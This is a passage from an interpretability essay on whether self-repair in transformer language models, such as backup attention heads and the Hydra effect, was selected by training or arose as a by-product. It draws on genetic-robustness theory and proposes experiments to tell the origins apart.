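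A connection that training shaped could just as well have developed to clear space or correct a common error as to repair damage. In any of these cases, it is more than the result of an arbitrary split of a fixed total, which is all that the simplest version of the balancing view requires.

Researchers could distinguish learned erasure from a layer's general response to its input by adding vectors to the residual stream instead of removing a head. They would hold the normalisation scales fixed and compare the effect of adding the head's usual output with that of adding a random vector of the same length. If later layers opposed only the head's output, they must have learned to respond to it, whereas equal opposition to both vectors would mean the response was not specific to the head.

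## Is self-repair selected robustness or a by-product?

McGrath and colleagues describe language models as "actively self-repairing", and Rushing and Nanda say they initially thought the repair was intentional. A training algorithm has no intentions, so these descriptions can only mean that training favoured self-repair because it protects the model against losing components. If self-repair developed for some other reason, the protection is a by-product, even if it works well.

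### Three possible origins

Training could have selected for self-repair because components did fail while the model was learning, either through dropout or through the rarer accidental failures proposed by the "natural dropout" conjecture. Self-repair could also follow from the architecture or from arithmetic, as when the final normalisation rescales what is left after a component is removed. Or the model could have learned to handle disturbances that occur naturally, such as misleading text or a poor prediction from an earlier layer, and the same responses happen to help when a researcher removes a component.

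Biologists face a similar question about genes. In yeast, up to half of the mutations that disable a gene hardly affect fitness. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) calls such robustness adaptive if natural selection favoured it as protection against mutations, intrinsic if it comes with the trait itself, and congruent if it is a side effect of protection against changes in the environment.

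They trace these categories to an old dispute about why one working copy of a gene is often as good as two. R. A. Fisher thought selection had favoured other genes that protect carriers of a faulty copy. Sewall Wright thought the protection came from chemistry, because the output of a chain of enzymes levels off as any one enzyme becomes more active, so losing half of that enzyme reduces the output little. J. B. S. Haldane thought organisms had evolved to make surplus enzyme for unusual conditions, so one working copy usually made enough.

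The comparison is limited because every population has mutations, whereas a model trained without dropout may never lose a component. According to de Visser and colleagues, the advantage of buffering against mutations is usually proportional to the mutation rate, so selection for robustness requires frequent damage.

Robustness to mutations has a congruent origin if it is a by-product of selection for robustness to environmental disturbances. Selection has far more opportunity to act on these disturbances than on mutations, because the variance that new mutations add to a trait in one generation is typically between a thousandth and a hundredth of the variance due to the environment. The imbalance is probably greater still in a language model, where the equivalent disturbances are the imperfect guesses that earlier layers make on almost every token.

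### When protection is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what selection would require. Suppose a component fails on a fraction $q$ of training examples. A backup lowers the loss by $B$ when the component is missing, and raises it by $C$ when the component is working. The backup lowers the average training loss if

$$qB > (1-q)\,C$$

With $B = 2$ and $C = 0.001$, the component has to fail on more than about one example in 2,000 for the backup to give a net benefit. If the component never fails, any positive $C$ makes the backup a net harm. Even if $C = 0$, weight decay would slowly shrink the backup.

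But $C$ can be negative, which means the backup also lowers the loss of the intact model. Training then favours the backup even if $q$ is zero, and the protection is a by-product. We therefore need to know how often components failed during training, and what the repairing components do when nothing is missing, to decide whether training selected self-repair.

### What a behaviour does now and why it arose

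McGrath and colleagues suggest that the Hydra effect may be useless once the model is in use but may have helped during training. They use a framework from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who distinguished four questions about any animal behaviour: how it works, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved.

For a language model, the question about evolution becomes which training pressure produced self-repair. Ablation experiments mostly show how self-repair works. For example, holding the backup heads at their normal outputs shows that their response helps preserve the answer, but it doesn't show why training produced that response.

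### Evidence for selection

Self-repair can restore much of what was lost, such as the 70% measured in the Chinchilla-type model. But a large repair is only weak evidence that training selected for self-repair, because rescaling by the final normalisation can restore more than half of a small loss.

The repair can depend on which heads are missing, which is more telling. Gong and colleagues scored the other heads in GPT-2 Small by how much more ablating each one mattered once the three name-copying heads were gone. In comparisons between one of the eight known backup heads and a random head from the rest, the backup scored higher 94% of the time.

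Gong and colleagues then removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets to match the original three in depth, in the damage they did to the task and in how much their removal changed the output. With these sets removed, the backups outscored the other heads only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backup heads therefore don't respond to damage in general. When the normalisation scales were held fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation didn't create the effect.

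We would expect such a specific response from heads that training had prepared as replacements, but also from heads that copy a name only when no earlier head has copied it. Heads of the second kind could have learned this rule to avoid copying names twice. Copy suppression is just as specific, and it corrects a mistake that the intact model makes.

This evidence also comes from GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI probably trained with dropout, so we can learn little from it about whether such specific backups develop without dropout. Gong and colleagues did test their score on other groups of heads, including induction heads and the S-inhibition heads that steer name copying. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

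### Evidence for a by-product

Protection against ablation has no value once a model is in use, but training could still have selected for it. Such selection is hard to argue for in Pythia and the Chinchilla-type model, whose developers used no dropout. Components would have had to fail by accident during training, and nobody has shown that this happens often enough to matter.

Rushing and Nanda became doubtful for a different reason. They write that at first "we assumed that models were intentionally self-repairing", but then they found that the final normalisation causes some of the repair. That effect is hardly intentional, and they suspect that further discoveries could explain many other cases in the same way.

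Normalisation accounts for only part of the repair, and they say their results don't show that all of it is a by-product. Their change of view is best read as a warning against inferring a purpose from an effect. One mechanism turned out to be incidental, which makes it easier to believe that others are too, but each still needs separate evidence.

The constant opposition that Ahmad and colleagues found also suggests that self-repair is a by-product. They measured how units responded to three strengths of an earlier signal, fitted a straight line, and used it to predict the response at two strengths in between. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of a unit's range. They also found 16 units that reinforced the signal, so weakening the signal also reduced those units' support for it. Selection for withstanding the loss of this signal would tend to work against such units. But Ahmad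 and colleagues chose which units to examine by the words they promote or suppress, so the proportion of reinforcing units may not be typical.

These results are evidence about how self-repair works more than about why it arose, because dropout can also favour a proportional response, as the two-component example showed.

### Models that recover from corrupted input

If self-repair carries over from coping with other disturbances, models should be able to cope with those disturbances, and the same components should help in both cases. Garg and Beck (2026) studied the first prediction in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* by corrupting the input and leaving the network intact.

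Two small attention-only transformers, with four and ten layers, were trained on error-free lists of numbers that follow an arithmetic rule, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They were then tested on whether they still predicted the correct next number when between 10% and 90% of the numbers in a list, but never the last one, were replaced with zeros or wrong numbers.

The larger model was right 95% of the time with 10% of the numbers set to zero, 67% of the time with 30% set to zero, and 23% of the time with half set to zero.

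The model never practised on corrupted lists, so such practice can't explain this recovery. A likelier source is redundancy in the lists. If the numbers rise by a constant step, any two intact neighbours reveal the step. A list of 40 numbers with half of them replaced still has about nine such pairs on average, and the intact last number gives the starting point for the prediction. The result therefore fits better with the account that overlapping clues in the data produce robustness than with the account that protection carries over from earlier disturbances.

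However, Garg and Beck trained both models with a dropout rate of 0.1, which disrupted the signals inside the network even though the input was clean. Learning to cope with dropout may have helped the models cope with missing numbers.

They also tested whether recovery depends on particular heads. In one layer at a time, they made four, six or all eight heads attend equally to every position up to the current one, which removes any preference for particular numbers. The table gives the results for all eight heads, averaged over the ten layers:

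| Numbers set to zero | Accuracy with normal attention | Accuracy with one layer's attention evened out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

Recovery evidently doesn't depend on the attention patterns of any one layer, at least on average. But the test measured accuracy, so it can't show whether other layers compensated, were already doing the same work, or had little to compensate for. The altered heads also still wrote an average of what they read, which may have been useful.

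Garg and Beck traced the recovery through the network by copying internal values from a run on the clean list into a run on the corrupted one. In the first layer, copying at a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as copying at an intact one. A few layers later, the intact positions had more effect, and by the end almost the whole effect was at the last position. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same broad pattern on questions with damaged wording. A transformer has to gather information at the last position to predict the next token, so this pattern isn't by itself evidence of a special repair process.

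Garg and Beck call recovery from corrupted input related to self-repair but distinct from it, and their results support that caution. They show that a model can tolerate corrupted input without having been trained on it, but not that this tolerance helps it withstand the loss of a component.

The case that self-repair carries over from learned corrections is stronger when those corrections address disturbances inside the model, such as the crude copying of names that Pythia later learns to suppress. If such a correction weakens after an ablation, the resulting repair is a by-product of the correction that training selected.

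### Tests that could separate the origins

The three origins lead to different predictions:

| Test | Selected because components failed | Follows from architecture or arithmetic | Carried over from other disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which damage does the model repair best? | The kind it met in training | Whatever the network's structure happens to favour | Damage that resembles the disturbances |
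| Can repair make the undamaged model worse? | Yes, if failures were common enough | Yes, but only as a side effect of something useful | Yes, on undisturbed text |
| When does repair disappear? | When components stop failing in training | When the architecture or calculation changes | When training no longer includes the disturbances |
| What do backup components do otherwise? | Possibly nothing | Their ordinary work | Correct errors or handle difficult text |

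The first test has a precedent in bacteria. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which *E. coli* evolved for 10,000 generations in a simple laboratory environment. Twelve artificial mutations then harmed the evolved bacteria at least as much as they harmed their ancestors. One possible reason is that the bacteria had become robust only to the kinds of mutation they naturally encountered.

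Researchers could train one language model with attention heads randomly removed and another with MLP layers randomly removed, then test both models by removing each kind of component. If training selects for robustness, each model should compensate better for the kind of removal used in its training. So far, the only evidence is a hint from models trained normally. Ahmad and colleagues disrupted the same signal using a second, unrelated method and found that the same units responded, which suggests that the response depends on which signal is lost rather than how it is lost.

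Whether a safeguard worsens normal performance can help show whether it was selected, because training would keep a harmful safeguard only if it helped often enough. In a computer simulation that de Visser and colleagues describe, digital organisms that evolved under a high mutation rate ended up less fit than those under a low rate, but mutations harmed them less. Garg and Beck found a similar trade-off when they trained their larger model further on corrupted lists. Training with half of the numbers corrupted raised the level of corruption at which the model's accuracy fell to 50%, from 40% of the numbers to 90%, and barely reduced its accuracy on clean lists. Training with 90% corrupted reduced its accuracy on clean lists from 99.9% to 60%.

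Researchers could test whether self-repair worsens a model's normal predictions by training one copy a little further so that its later components respond less to ablations, and giving a second copy the same amount of ordinary training. If the first copy then predicted normal text better than the second, the response had been hurting the intact model. If it predicted worse, the response had been useful to the intact model and would not need to be explained as protection against damage.

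A more direct test is to remove the suspected pressure. Biologists usually can't examine the ancestor a living species had before robustness evolved, but a developer can save every checkpoint and train the same model again. To test for carry-over, researchers could repeat Garg and Beck's experiment without dropout, training one model on clean lists and another on corrupted ones. They would then ablate heads in both models on clean lists and measure self-repair. If there is carry-over, the model trained on corrupted lists should show more self-repair. If that model is only better at tolerating bad input, the two abilities are probably separate.

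A finer test would be whether the same heads are responsible for recovery from both corrupted words and ablated heads. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (Lehner, 2010) made the equivalent comparison for all of yeast's nonessential genes and found that those that protect against environmental or random changes also protect against mutations, about equally well. In a language model, researchers could hold one later head at its normal output and measure how much this harms recovery from a corrupted word, then from an ablated head. Repeating this for every later head would show whether the heads that matter more for one kind of recovery also matter more for the other.

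Even a strong correlation would need careful interpretation. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* points out that separate selection for each kind of robustness could make both appear in the same genes, and it reports patterns that carry-over alone can't explain. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* tests carry-over in models of bacterial metabolism by checking whether bacteria that can live on more nutrients also withstand the loss of more genes, and rejects it as the explanation there. Biology therefore offers a way to test the idea in language models, but not a general answer.

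The remaining test is whether other functions explain why backup components exist. de Visser and colleagues write that a buffer with no other function would be excellent evidence of adaptive or congruent robustness. They add that heat-shock proteins, which help other proteins keep their shape and can mask the effects of mutations, often have vital functions in undisturbed cells too. GPT-2 Small's backup heads are similar, since they also copy names when no head is missing.

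To find a pure spare, researchers would start with every component that contributes more after some ablation. They would remove each one from the intact model and measure the loss on a very large sample of ordinary text, because a component may be useful only on rare passages. They would then test any component that seemed useless on misspelled, contradictory and misleading text. If it helped there, it could be a safeguard against bad input that also happens to protect against ablation.
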